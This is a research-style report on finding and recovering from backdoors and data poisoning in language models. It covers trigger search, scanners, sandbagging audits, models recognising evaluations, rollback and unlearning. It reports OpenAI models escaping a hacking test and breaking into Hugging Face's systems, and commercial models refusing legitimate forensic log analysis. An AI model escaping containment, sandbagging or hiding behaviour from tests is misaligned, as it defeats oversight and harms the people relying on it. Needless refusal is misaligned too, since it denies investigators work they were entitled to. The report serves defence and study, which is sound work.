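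Compression complicates this check because developers often serve smaller builds of a model, and compressing the weights changes the files. Every build therefore needs its own approved hash. If someone altered the weights just before compression, the developer would approve the hash of a tampered build. Repeating the compression from the approved checkpoint on a separate machine would reveal the tampering, if the software gives the same output each time.

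Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that attackers can tamper with the code that runs a model as well as with its weights, so the developer should hash that code too. Customers who use a model over the internet can't check either one, because they never see the files.

A model poisoned during training passes a hash check, because the developer computes the approved hash after training. But if a misbehaving model's hash matches, an investigator can rule out that someone swapped the weights after approval, so the cause probably lies in the training or in the surrounding software.

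### What behavioural tests find

In a behavioural test, testers ask the model questions and score its answers. Such tests work well when the corruption affects many answers. If a model slants one political answer in ten, a test of 100 varied political questions will produce about ten slanted answers, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 38,000. Asking the same question about rival parties can make the slant easier to see. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily.

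A narrower bias is much easier to miss. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, for testing detection methods. Some were hostile towards one famous person. In the strongest version at each model size, 55 to 100 per cent of answers about that person were negative, and the hostility appeared in at most 3 per cent of answers to other prompts. A tester would notice the bias within a few questions about that person, but would probably see nothing wrong after asking only about other celebrities.

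The poisoned models' average accuracy on four standard general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 per cent of that of a matching model trained without poison. But scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers, shifted by up to 10 per cent. They fell in models with a backdoor that disabled refusals and rose in those with planted negative sentiment. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could treat an unusual score as a warning. However, they measured the shift against the unpoisoned model, which they say real defenders will not have, and harmless fine-tuning might well change the score too.

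### Counting the possible triggers

A backdoor tied to an unknown phrase is harder to find because there are so many phrases to try:

**number of possible triggers = (vocabulary size)^(length in tokens)**

The table uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many modern models exceed, and assumes that a tester can try a million triggers a second.

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
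|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | Less than a second |
| 2 tokens | About 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 3 tokens | About 33 trillion | About a year |
| 5 tokens | About 3 × 10²² | About a billion years |

The search is often easier than this count suggests, because many backdoors also respond to approximate triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) planted a backdoor with a five-token trigger in several models. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. Another family of models responded much less often to partial triggers, and the researchers warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a closer match.

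There are far fewer meaningful triggers, such as names, than arbitrary strings. A tester could ask ten questions about each of a million people, companies and places with 10 million prompts. The tester may not even need the exact trigger. In one of the ToxScreen models, a backdoor tied to one American politician also responded to the names of others, in up to 97 per cent of tests. The tester still has to recognise the misbehaviour, which is easy with open hostility but hard with a subtle security flaw in a long program.

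Hughes and colleagues tested how well a defender could find a backdoor's trigger with access to the model's weights and a specific behaviour to look for, but without the training data or a clean copy of the model. They inserted about 24,000 single tokens into about 150 prompts, one token at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the experiment shows how well a defender could recognise it there. A defender looking for a longer trigger would have no such list. Three gradient-based search methods never found the real trigger.

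The method also produced many false leads. In one model, 97 per cent of the random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. The team then measured how much each token changed the link between the behaviour and the model's weights, which removed most of the false leads while keeping nearly all the real triggers. A developer has good reason not to release a model that misbehaves in response to random text, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

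Knowing a model's harmful action isn't always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what circumstances would make a model take a known action, and they studied only triggers with a meaning. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Looking at internal activity

As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts an early experiment, from 2024, in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one prompt that set off the behaviour and one that did not, the probes would rate the first as more suspicious more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers had trained the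 probes on general contrasts that contained no information about the trigger.

The researchers deliberately altered the models in the experiment and had the triggers they needed to test the probes. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that defenders rarely have prompts that activate an unknown backdoor. A probe has nothing to detect until someone triggers the backdoor. It would be more useful as an alarm after release, when an attacker has to supply the trigger.

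In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined how backdoors work in models with up to 24 billion weights that had learned during pretraining to switch language when a trigger appeared. They identified the ten attention heads (small units of the attention mechanism) most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in representing the output language. Between three and six heads were in both groups. The backdoor had apparently reused existing parts of the model, so an inspector can't expect to find a separate component for it.

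Detecting a trigger is also different from controlling what it does. *LLM Forensics* (2026), another study of language-switching backdoors, used the model's internal patterns to distinguish prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the patterns that best revealed the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. The researchers knew the triggers in this study too.

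#### Searching for memorised triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for defenders who do not know the trigger. It relies on backdoored models tending to repeat poisoned examples they have memorised. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs. It picks out recurring strings and checks how the model reacts to each one. With a real trigger, the model's attention mechanism tends to link the rest of the prompt only weakly to the trigger, and the response becomes more predictable and differs sharply from the normal one. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

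The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which it had poisoned itself, and 13 clean ones. When triggered, 41 of the backdoored models repeated a fixed sentence and the other six wrote insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88 per cent) and five of the six. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on the clean models.

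These are the best published results for a defender who starts without the trigger, but they leave a lot of uncertainty. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13. The final step used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a different behaviour might need a measure that nobody has thought to include. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

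The scanner may also work less well on models that have memorised their poisoned examples less strongly. The team planted all its backdoors through fine-tuning, which can expose a model to poisoned examples much more intensively than a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus would. Another research group, whose method is described below, found only weak signs that one of its backdoored models had memorised its poisoned examples.

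Results from another scanner, BAIT, show why independent tests are important. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives average scores of 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for rival methods, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it detected 43, 77 and 92 per cent of the backdoors in three model families and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. The two measures are not directly comparable, and Bullwinkel's team had a competing scanner to promote. Still, a detection rate, including Microsoft's 88 per cent, may not hold for models that somebody else has altered.

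#### Comparing the model with a clean one

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model with a public model assumed to be clean. The researchers first train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten questions and look for the groups where the activations differ most.

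The tests covered 12 suspect models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights. The table shows results for groups that a tester could have included without knowing the exact trigger. The last column gives the difference in activations, in standard deviations above the normal level.

| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Revealing group of questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, altered by the researchers | Quotes the villain to obsessive Harry Potter fans | Harry Potter | 6.1 |
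| Gemma 2, altered by others | Deliberately does badly on tests | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| OLMo 3, altered by others | Cheats on coding tasks | Descriptions of automatic grading | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Possible political censorship | Topics sensitive in China | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek, as released | Possible political censorship | Topics sensitive in China | 0.9 |

The signal was strongest in models altered for research. Testing the two models in their released form is closer to a real investigation, because nobody outside the companies knows whether anyone planted the behaviour. These two models showed weaker signals across the whole set of questions, and Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the comparison can't establish intent.

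The method produces leads for a person to follow up. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 5 per cent of the groups (26 of 518) would exceed the researchers' threshold by chance, so even a clean model would produce some leads. The researchers also made the task easier by writing a few of the groups to lie close to the known triggers. The method isn't expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string with no related topics. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, the backdoor worked on only 13 to 48 per cent of triggers, down from all of them. This is encouraging, but they tried it with only one backdoor.

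A company that has fine-tuned a model can compare it with the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this comparison neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. But if the original model already contained a backdoor, the comparison would probably not reveal it.

#### Translating activity into words

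People can't interpret lists of activations directly, so researchers at Anthropic trained models to describe them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to carry information about the model's internal state.

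On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is useful for downloaded models, whose training data is often unavailable. But the tool's training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a plausible sentence about what a model is "thinking" is a lead to check by other means, as the team did in its case studies.

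### Blind audits

A blind audit is a fairer test of what investigators could do in practice, because they don't know which models have been altered or how. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025, and investigators looked for a hidden objective in a model. Haselhorst and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that finding such behaviour is feasible but takes a lot of work. The audit was less informative about false alarms, because it included no harmless models designed to mislead the investigators.

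*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, could be detected. One team prepared five versions of a model with 70 billion weights. Two were sandbagging and did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed.

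In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the harmless oddities also triggered them. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the investigators could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

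Tossing a coin for each model would give two or three correct verdicts on average. With so few models, the result doesn't show that the investigators were worse than guessing, but it gives little reason to trust their verdicts. They also knew what kind of behaviour to look for, which investigators of a real compromise might not.

After training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer that only wants an accurate measure of a model's abilities can use this method anyway, but an investigator looking for sabotage still has to determine whether the model was sandbagging.

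### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests rely on a model acting the same way during a test as it does in use. A simple backdoor stays hidden when the test doesn't include its trigger, even if the model can't tell that it is being tested. A more capable model with a secret loyalty might recognise the test and behave well on purpose.

Current models recognise some tests. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translation tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Both findings make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though neither suggests that anyone sabotaged these models.

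Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This gives developers more reason to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already uses tools that translate this activity into text for some of the monitors on its working systems, but Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

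Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers severe, undiscovered pervasive misalignment very unlikely. The report's limitations include the possibility that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Backdoors are context-dependent by design, so they belong to the category about which the company is less certain.

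### What a clean result means

"No hidden behaviour found" describes the outcome of certain tests, whereas "no hidden behaviour present" is a claim about the model. How far the first supports the second depends on how many hidden behaviours the tests would miss:

**chance of a backdoor after a clean result = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))**

Here *p* is the chance of a backdoor before testing, *m* is the share of backdoors the test misses, and *f* is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 per cent and uses a scanner that misses 12 per cent of backdoors and raises no false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3 per cent.

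This calculation works only if the suspected backdoor resembles the ones in the scanner's tests. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it is of a kind the scanner can't detect, the suspicion falls only to about 6 per cent. If the scanner definitely can't detect it, the suspicion stays at 10 per cent, however many times the investigator repeats the scan. Nearly all published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted and understood. Nobody knows how closely these resemble what a capable attacker would plant, so nobody can give a reliable value of *m* for an unknown case.

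Developers could better estimate how often auditors miss hidden behaviours by testing them. One team would plant various hidden behaviours in isolated copies of the model under investigation, and the auditors would look for them without knowing which copies were altered. If the auditors found all 30 of 30 planted behaviours, their miss rate for behaviours of that kind would probably be below 10 per cent, since auditors who missed 10 per cent would have only about a 4 per cent chance of a perfect score. Some copies should be left unaltered so the developers also learn how often the auditors raise false alarms. The test would be most informative if the first team planted behaviours the auditors had never practised on.

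Testing a model with several methods gives more assurance than using one, provided they don't all fail on the same backdoors. For example, a scanner that relies on the model having memorised the poisoned data has different weaknesses from a comparison with a clean model. Two scanners that both look for leaked training examples may miss the same backdoors. A complete, searchable log of the training data would also help.

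Monitoring after release covers the prompts that an attacker actually sends, which no earlier test can do. It may catch the hidden behaviour only after it has done some harm, but investigators can then find the trigger in the recorded prompt. Once the developer knows the trigger, it can check which of its other models respond to it. A developer that keeps the weights can also retest an old model when better tools become available.

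## Recovering after late discovery

When a developer finds hidden behaviour in a model months after release, shutting out the intruder does not repair the damage. The corrupted weights may be running on thousands of servers, and other models may have learned from them. The developer has to work out when the corruption began and what it affected, then go back to an uncorrupted version and rebuild from there.

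NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) covers most of these steps for ordinary cyberattacks. Responders contain the incident, preserve evidence, establish what happened and how far it spread, restore systems from sound backups, and test the systems before returning them to service. NIST refers readers to a 2016 guide for more detail on recovery. It has not finished a version of its security framework for AI. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and the agency was still reviewing them in November, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*.

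The general guidance is more useful for removing the intruder's access than for repairing the model. One of NIST's remedies is to replace compromised files with clean versions, but every copy of the finished model came from the same corrupted training run, so the developer has to make a clean one.

### Containing the damage and keeping the evidence

NIST defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. For a corrupted model, that means cancelling the credentials the attacker used and pausing any training run that reads the suspect data. It also means stopping the suspect model from writing training text for other models or scoring their answers. NIST notes that some organisations let an attacker continue in an isolated system to gather more evidence, and warns that this can be dangerous. After late discovery, there is usually little attacker activity left to watch, unless the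 attacker is an insider who still works at the organisation.

Staff should suspend all automatic deletion on the first day. If the company keeps logs for 90 days, it loses another day of evidence with each day of delay. Preserving old checkpoints is equally urgent and costs less than it may seem. A developer that saved the K2 flagship once every 5,000 steps would have 90 copies of the weights, totalling about 68 terabytes. The weights alone are enough to test when a behaviour first appeared, but to continue the run exactly, the developer would also need the optimizer's running averages, the code and the order of the data.

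NIST recommends that investigators record their own actions and protect those records from alteration. This is especially sensible if a colleague may be the saboteur. Investigators should work on copies and keep the originals where nobody can overwrite them.

### Dating the compromise and tracing its reach

Access logs can show when someone entered the cluster, and a log of training batches can show when the run first read an unapproved file. If neither survives, investigators who know the trigger can try it on each saved checkpoint and find the earliest one that responds.

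This test gives the latest date on which the corruption could have begun. It may have begun earlier, because a model has to train on enough poisoned documents before a backdoor works. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, some backdoors that rarely worked after pretraining emerged during later training on clean data. A checkpoint that does not respond to the trigger may therefore already be poisoned.

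Next, investigators need to list everything the corruption could have reached. NIST warns that a superficial search can leave an incident running undetected on other targets. Its guidance covers computers and services, but a corrupted dataset spreads through training. Investigators can start by listing every model trained on the dataset. They then add fine-tuned copies of those models, text those models generated, data they filtered, and any models trained on that text or data. They repeat these steps for each model they add until they find nothing new.

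A model on the list has been exposed but is not necessarily corrupt. For example, a student model may have learned nothing harmful from a backdoored teacher if the trigger never appeared in the training text. The developer can use the list to decide which models to test first and which to keep out of further training until they have been tested.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a training run lasts 100 days, and the developer releases the model on day 100. On day 30, an intruder slips poisoned files into the training data, and the model trains on them until the run ends. A user finds the trigger by accident on day 300, 200 days after release.

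Two companies suffer this same attack. Both kept their checkpoints. Company A also kept its logs, but Company B deletes logs after 90 days, so its oldest log entry dates from day 210. The model had already been on sale for 110 days by then, so Company B has no logs of the training run.

Each company has to choose its last trusted point, the latest checkpoint that it can show to predate the corruption. Everything after that point is lost work:

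**lost share = (length of the run − last trusted point) / length of the run**

Company A's batch log shows that the run first loaded the poisoned files on day 30, so the company can go back to a checkpoint from day 29 and lose 71 per cent of the run. Company B knows only that the trigger works on every checkpoint from day 41 onwards. Its run must have loaded poisoned data by then, but the company can't tell how much earlier, so it can trust only the starting point and loses the whole run.

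Each company also has three models derived from the main one. The first is a small model trained on the main model's answers, which took the equivalent of 15 days on the full cluster. The second is a coding model that a separate team fine-tuned from the main model's weights, which took five days. That team downloaded the weights on day 150 and told nobody, so the download log is the only record of the coding model. The third is the main model's successor, which has been in training for 60 days. For the last 20, its training data has included text generated by the corrupted model.

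| Work to repeat, in days on the full cluster | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 71 | 100 |
| Small model | 15 | 15 |
| Successor | 20 | 20 |
| Coding model | 5 | Not found |
| Total | 111 | 135, with one corrupted model still in use |

Even for Company A, the derived models bring the total cost above that of the original run. Company B spends more but fixes less of the damage. It could have found the coding model from a log, but the log expired long before anyone had a reason to read it.

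Company B might still avoid a full restart if its training is repeatable and it kept the approved data and code. It could use them to replay intervals between checkpoints and compare the results with the saved checkpoints. With 90 checkpoints and poison in every interval after day 30, a binary search could find the start in about seven replays. These would take around eight days on the full cluster and save 29 days. The search could miss the start if some later intervals contained no poison.

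If Company A's logs also show that the intruder was in the cluster from day 22, the company must choose between resuming from day 29 and resuming from day 21. The first known change came on day 30, but an earlier one may not have been logged. Resuming from day 21 would mean repeating another eight days of work. If the company resumes from day 29 and later discovers an earlier change, it will have to repeat 79 days. Counting only computing time, day 21 is the better choice if the chance of an earlier change is above 8/79, or about 10 per cent. The real threshold should be lower, because a second corrupted release would also harm users.

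### Rolling back or retraining

A rollback resumes training from the last trusted checkpoint, with the poisoned files removed and the intruder's access closed off. It repeats less work than any other method that discards the corrupted weights, but it only helps when the corruption arrived partway through. If poisoned web pages were scattered through the corpus from the beginning, the model may have trained on some of them on the first day, in which case even perfect logs would show no clean checkpoint after the start of the run.

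NIST advises organisations to check backups for signs of compromise, file corruption and other integrity problems before restoring them. A matching hash cannot rule out corruption that occurred before the hash was recorded, so organisations have to decide whether to trust a checkpoint mostly from its date and the records of what went into it.

Full retraining starts again from fresh weights, with data that the developer has newly collected or rechecked. It works even if the developer has misdated the attack, but only if the machines are no longer compromised. NIST says it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system when the attackers are highly sophisticated and their methods remain partly unknown. On a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, that could cost more than the training run.

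A developer may prefer to remove the documents it has identified as poisoned and retrain on the rest, but this can fail completely if some poison remains. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested this approach on image classifiers after altering 1 per cent of the training images. Removing 80 per cent of the altered images before retraining was not enough to undo the harm. In a set of 50,000 images, 100 altered ones would remain. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, likewise warn that the new model can learn the same trigger from poison the developer missed.

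These were small image models, but the result fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model. The practical lesson is to remove more than the pages known to be poisoned. If investigators trace 200 poisoned pages to one supplier, the developer should probably drop everything from that supplier. Most pretraining corpora are large enough to do without it, and the developer then doesn't need to recognise each poisoned page.

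### Repairing the existing weights

Retraining is slow and expensive, so developers have good reason to look for a way to repair the model they have. Goel and colleagues point out that they may also want to avoid interrupting the service. One option is simply to continue training on clean data. Another is unlearning, which edits a model to remove what it learned from particular examples. In its simplest form, unlearning reverses the sign of the usual training step:

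**new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient on the poisoned examples**

Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples does the opposite of ordinary training: it makes the model worse at predicting them. Too many steps also damage the model's other knowledge.

In the best-known test of unlearning methods, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tried eight of them on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights. They gave each method generous conditions, with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 per cent of the computing used in the original training. None consistently matched retraining without the poisoned examples.

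The results were most encouraging for attacks that made the classifier worse overall, at least with further clean training, one of the eight methods. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on test images after such an attack.

| Model | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Poisoned | 81.7 |
| After further clean training | 87.7 |
| After the simple reversed step | 10.0 |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2 |

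Further clean training recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy. The reversed step reduced the classifier to 10 per cent accuracy, which is what random guessing achieves with ten kinds of image. Further clean training typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, however, and because the model remained accurate on everything else, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

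Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo. First, poisoned examples shift the weights further than ordinary examples do, so reversing the shift takes more computation. Second, they seem to shift the weights in a direction that clean examples barely affect. Clean text contains no trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to one. The evidence for both explanations comes from much simpler models, for which the researchers could calculate the ideal repair.

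*MUBox* (2025), a broader comparison of unlearning methods, also found that their success against poisoning varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack. Unlearning is even harder when only some of the poison is known. One method that Goel and colleagues tested removed a backdoor when they had identified only 10 per cent of the poisoned images, but it failed completely when the attack swapped labels. Schoepf and Foster later improved on this method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

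#### The 2026 summarisation study

More recent results look better. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of nine summarisation models, the largest with 13 billion weights. The poisoned models wrote summaries with the wrong sentiment, toxic language, false facts or biased descriptions of people. To find the responsible examples, they estimated how strongly each had influenced the model and checked the most influential fifth for signs of these problems. They then applied the reversed step in small amounts, stopping if the summaries became noticeably worse.

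| Method | Behaviour removed, per cent | Time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the poison | 100 | 18 |
| Unlearning | 85.3 | 14, plus 14 to find the poison |
| Removing the most affected parts of the network | 70.0 | 8 |

Unlearning barely affected the quality of ordinary summaries. A standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, scored from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.004. But the planted behaviour persisted in roughly one case in seven. Thota and Nilizadeh say their method needs only a sixth to a quarter of the resources of full retraining, but according to the timings in the table, it saved only four minutes, or lost ten if the search for the poison is included. For the larger models, the search took about three hours and each round of unlearning about eight minutes, compared with several hours for each retraining.

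The search also worked less well when the attacker adapted to it. In one such test, the share of poisoned examples it found fell from 90.4 to 73.8 per cent.

The conditions in this study were very different from those in the worked example. The fine-tuning sets held at most 30,000 examples, whereas the K2 flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its first phase and has 29 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. The study also did not test hidden triggers, because the poisoned behaviour appeared in ordinary summaries. And in fine-tuning, a developer can easily start again from the original model. Unlearning would be most valuable where retraining takes months, but nobody appears to have shown that it works in those cases.

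| Remedy | Computing for the main model in the example | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 71 days | The corruption began earlier than the records suggest |
| Full retraining | 100 days | The new data, code or machines are also compromised |
| Removing data and retraining | Up to 100 days | Some poison remains |
| Further clean training | 10 days, at the limit set by Pawelczyk and colleagues | A backdoor survives |
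| Unlearning | 10 days, at the same limit | The behaviour survives, or the model loses other abilities |

A developer that discovers a backdoor in a leading model should plan to roll back or retrain. If the corrupted model would otherwise stay in service unchanged while the replacement is in training, clean training or unlearning may still be worth trying as a temporary measure. If the attack instead degraded the model's general performance, the developer may have no reason to start again, provided that further training restores performance and investigators are confident that the attacker planted nothing else.

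### What Hugging Face could and could not verify

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. There is no sign that they were trying to poison anything, but many developers depend on Hugging Face, so the company had to find out whether the models had changed anything.

The recorded activity ran from 9 to 13 July and ended after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had closed the weaknesses used to get in, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution, and it advised users to do the same with their access tokens.

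Hugging Face did much of this without knowing who was responsible. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them and that OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack.

To reconstruct events, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because the logs looked like an attack, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The company recommends having such a model ready in advance. A developer investigating its own models should also check that the model helping with the investigation wasn't exposed to the corruption.

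In the Hugging Face incident, the intruders left fragments of test code that responders could not tell apart from real malware. The company therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Rob Lee, who summarised the incident for the training organisation SANS. Lee argues that rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct a confusing attack in full. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which he co-wrote, also credits the large-scale replacement of credentials. Lee's argument for rebuilding also favours retraining a suspect model over repairing it, but retraining a large model takes far longer than rebuilding a server.

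Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" in public models, datasets and hosted applications, meaning that investigators looked and found nothing. It described its published software packages and container images (the bundles of software from which servers start) as "verified clean". That is a claim about the files themselves, and it normally requires comparing them with something trustworthy, such as a known hash or a fresh build from source code.

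Finding no trace of tampering is more reassuring when the search was likely to find one if tampering had occurred. Suppose investigators initially put the chance of tampering at 5 per cent, and tampering would have left a trace in the logs 80 per cent of the time. Finding no trace lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If tampering would have left a trace only 30 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 3.6 per cent.

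SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reported that no public models, datasets or applications "were tampered with". That may be true, but it is a stronger claim than Hugging Face made. Dubach similarly warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the fact that nobody shipped an unauthorised package does not show that the intruders lacked the access to do so.

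Early findings can also change. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller, 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). According to breached.company, the four accounts available by 26 August, each from a different organisation, agreed on the forensic evidence but contradicted early reports of a single agent acting over one weekend. A company still investigating should date its findings and list what it has checked, so that customers know which assurances may need revising.

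"Verified clean" is rarely an accurate description of a trained model. A developer can verify that the weights match the approved file and, with good enough records, that the training run used only approved data and code. But its confidence that the approved data contained no poison depends on how thoroughly people looked for it.

### Testing the replacement and returning it to service

NIST recommends fixing the root cause of an incident before restored systems go back into use. If the developer knows how the poisoned files got in but leaves that route open, the replacement model may be corrupted in the same way.

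Testers should then try the known trigger on both the old model and the new one. If the old model doesn't respond, the test may be broken. If the trigger has no effect on the new model in 300 varied prompts, it probably works less than 1 per cent of the time. Testers should also try variations on the trigger and run the broader searches for hidden behaviour, since an attacker who planted one backdoor may have planted others.

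The replacement model will differ from the original even if retraining goes well, because small rounding differences add up and post-training has to be redone on the new weights. The developer therefore needs to repeat all its capability and safety tests. Customers may need to repeat theirs too, because a prompt that worked well on the old model may not work on the new one.

NIST also advises monitoring restored systems and using set criteria to decide when recovery is over. One criterion might be that every exposed model on the list has passed its tests, been retrained or been retired. The developer should set the criteria before it has results, when it is less tempted to stop early. It should also keep the corrupted weights in isolation, because investigators may find a second trigger years later and need the weights to test it.

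### When to withdraw a model on suspicion

Proof may take weeks, and the model will be answering questions all that time. A simple comparison helps whoever has the authority to withdraw it:

**withdraw the model if p × H > C**

Here *p* is the chance that the model is corrupted, *H* is the expected harm per day of keeping a corrupted model in service, and *C* is the cost per day of withdrawing the model. Suppose that withdrawing a coding agent costs customers and the company $1 million a day, and that a corrupted agent would do $50 million of damage a day. Withdrawal is then justified if the chance of corruption is above 2 per cent. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, the harm could be smaller than the cost of withdrawal, so even strong suspicion might not justify withdrawing it.

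Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the company has reason to withdraw a suspect model early. It can restore the service the same day if the suspicion proves wrong, whereas withdrawing a sabotaged model does nothing about the flawed code that customers have already installed.

Suspicion alone should not be enough to withdraw a model. Models often make odd mistakes, and a company that withdrew one after every strange answer could not keep a service running. Attackers could also disrupt the service just by spreading a false rumour of a backdoor. A repeatable trigger, an unexplained change to a checkpoint or an unapproved file in the training data is much better evidence than a complaint that a model seems biased.

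Instead of withdrawing the model, the developer can take away an agent's ability to run commands, stop serving the most sensitive customers, or block prompts that contain the suspected trigger. Blocking is the least reliable of these, because many backdoors also respond to variations of the trigger. The developer can also switch customers to an older model if it has checked that model's training data. In the worked example, neither the coding model nor the successor would be a safe substitute.

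Open weights can't be withdrawn in this way. The developer can remove the download and warn users, but copies will remain on machines it does not control.

### What users have to recheck

Users still have to deal with whatever the model did while it was in service. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding agent that leaves companies and government agencies rewriting years of work because they can't tell which code is safe.

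That outcome is plausible only if users cannot narrow the search. Suppose a company accepted 150 changes a day from the coding model over 200 days. Reviewing all 30,000 changes at 20 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's work. If 5 per cent of the changes affect logins, payments or other sensitive functions, reviewing those first would take 500 hours, which a small team could finish in a few weeks.

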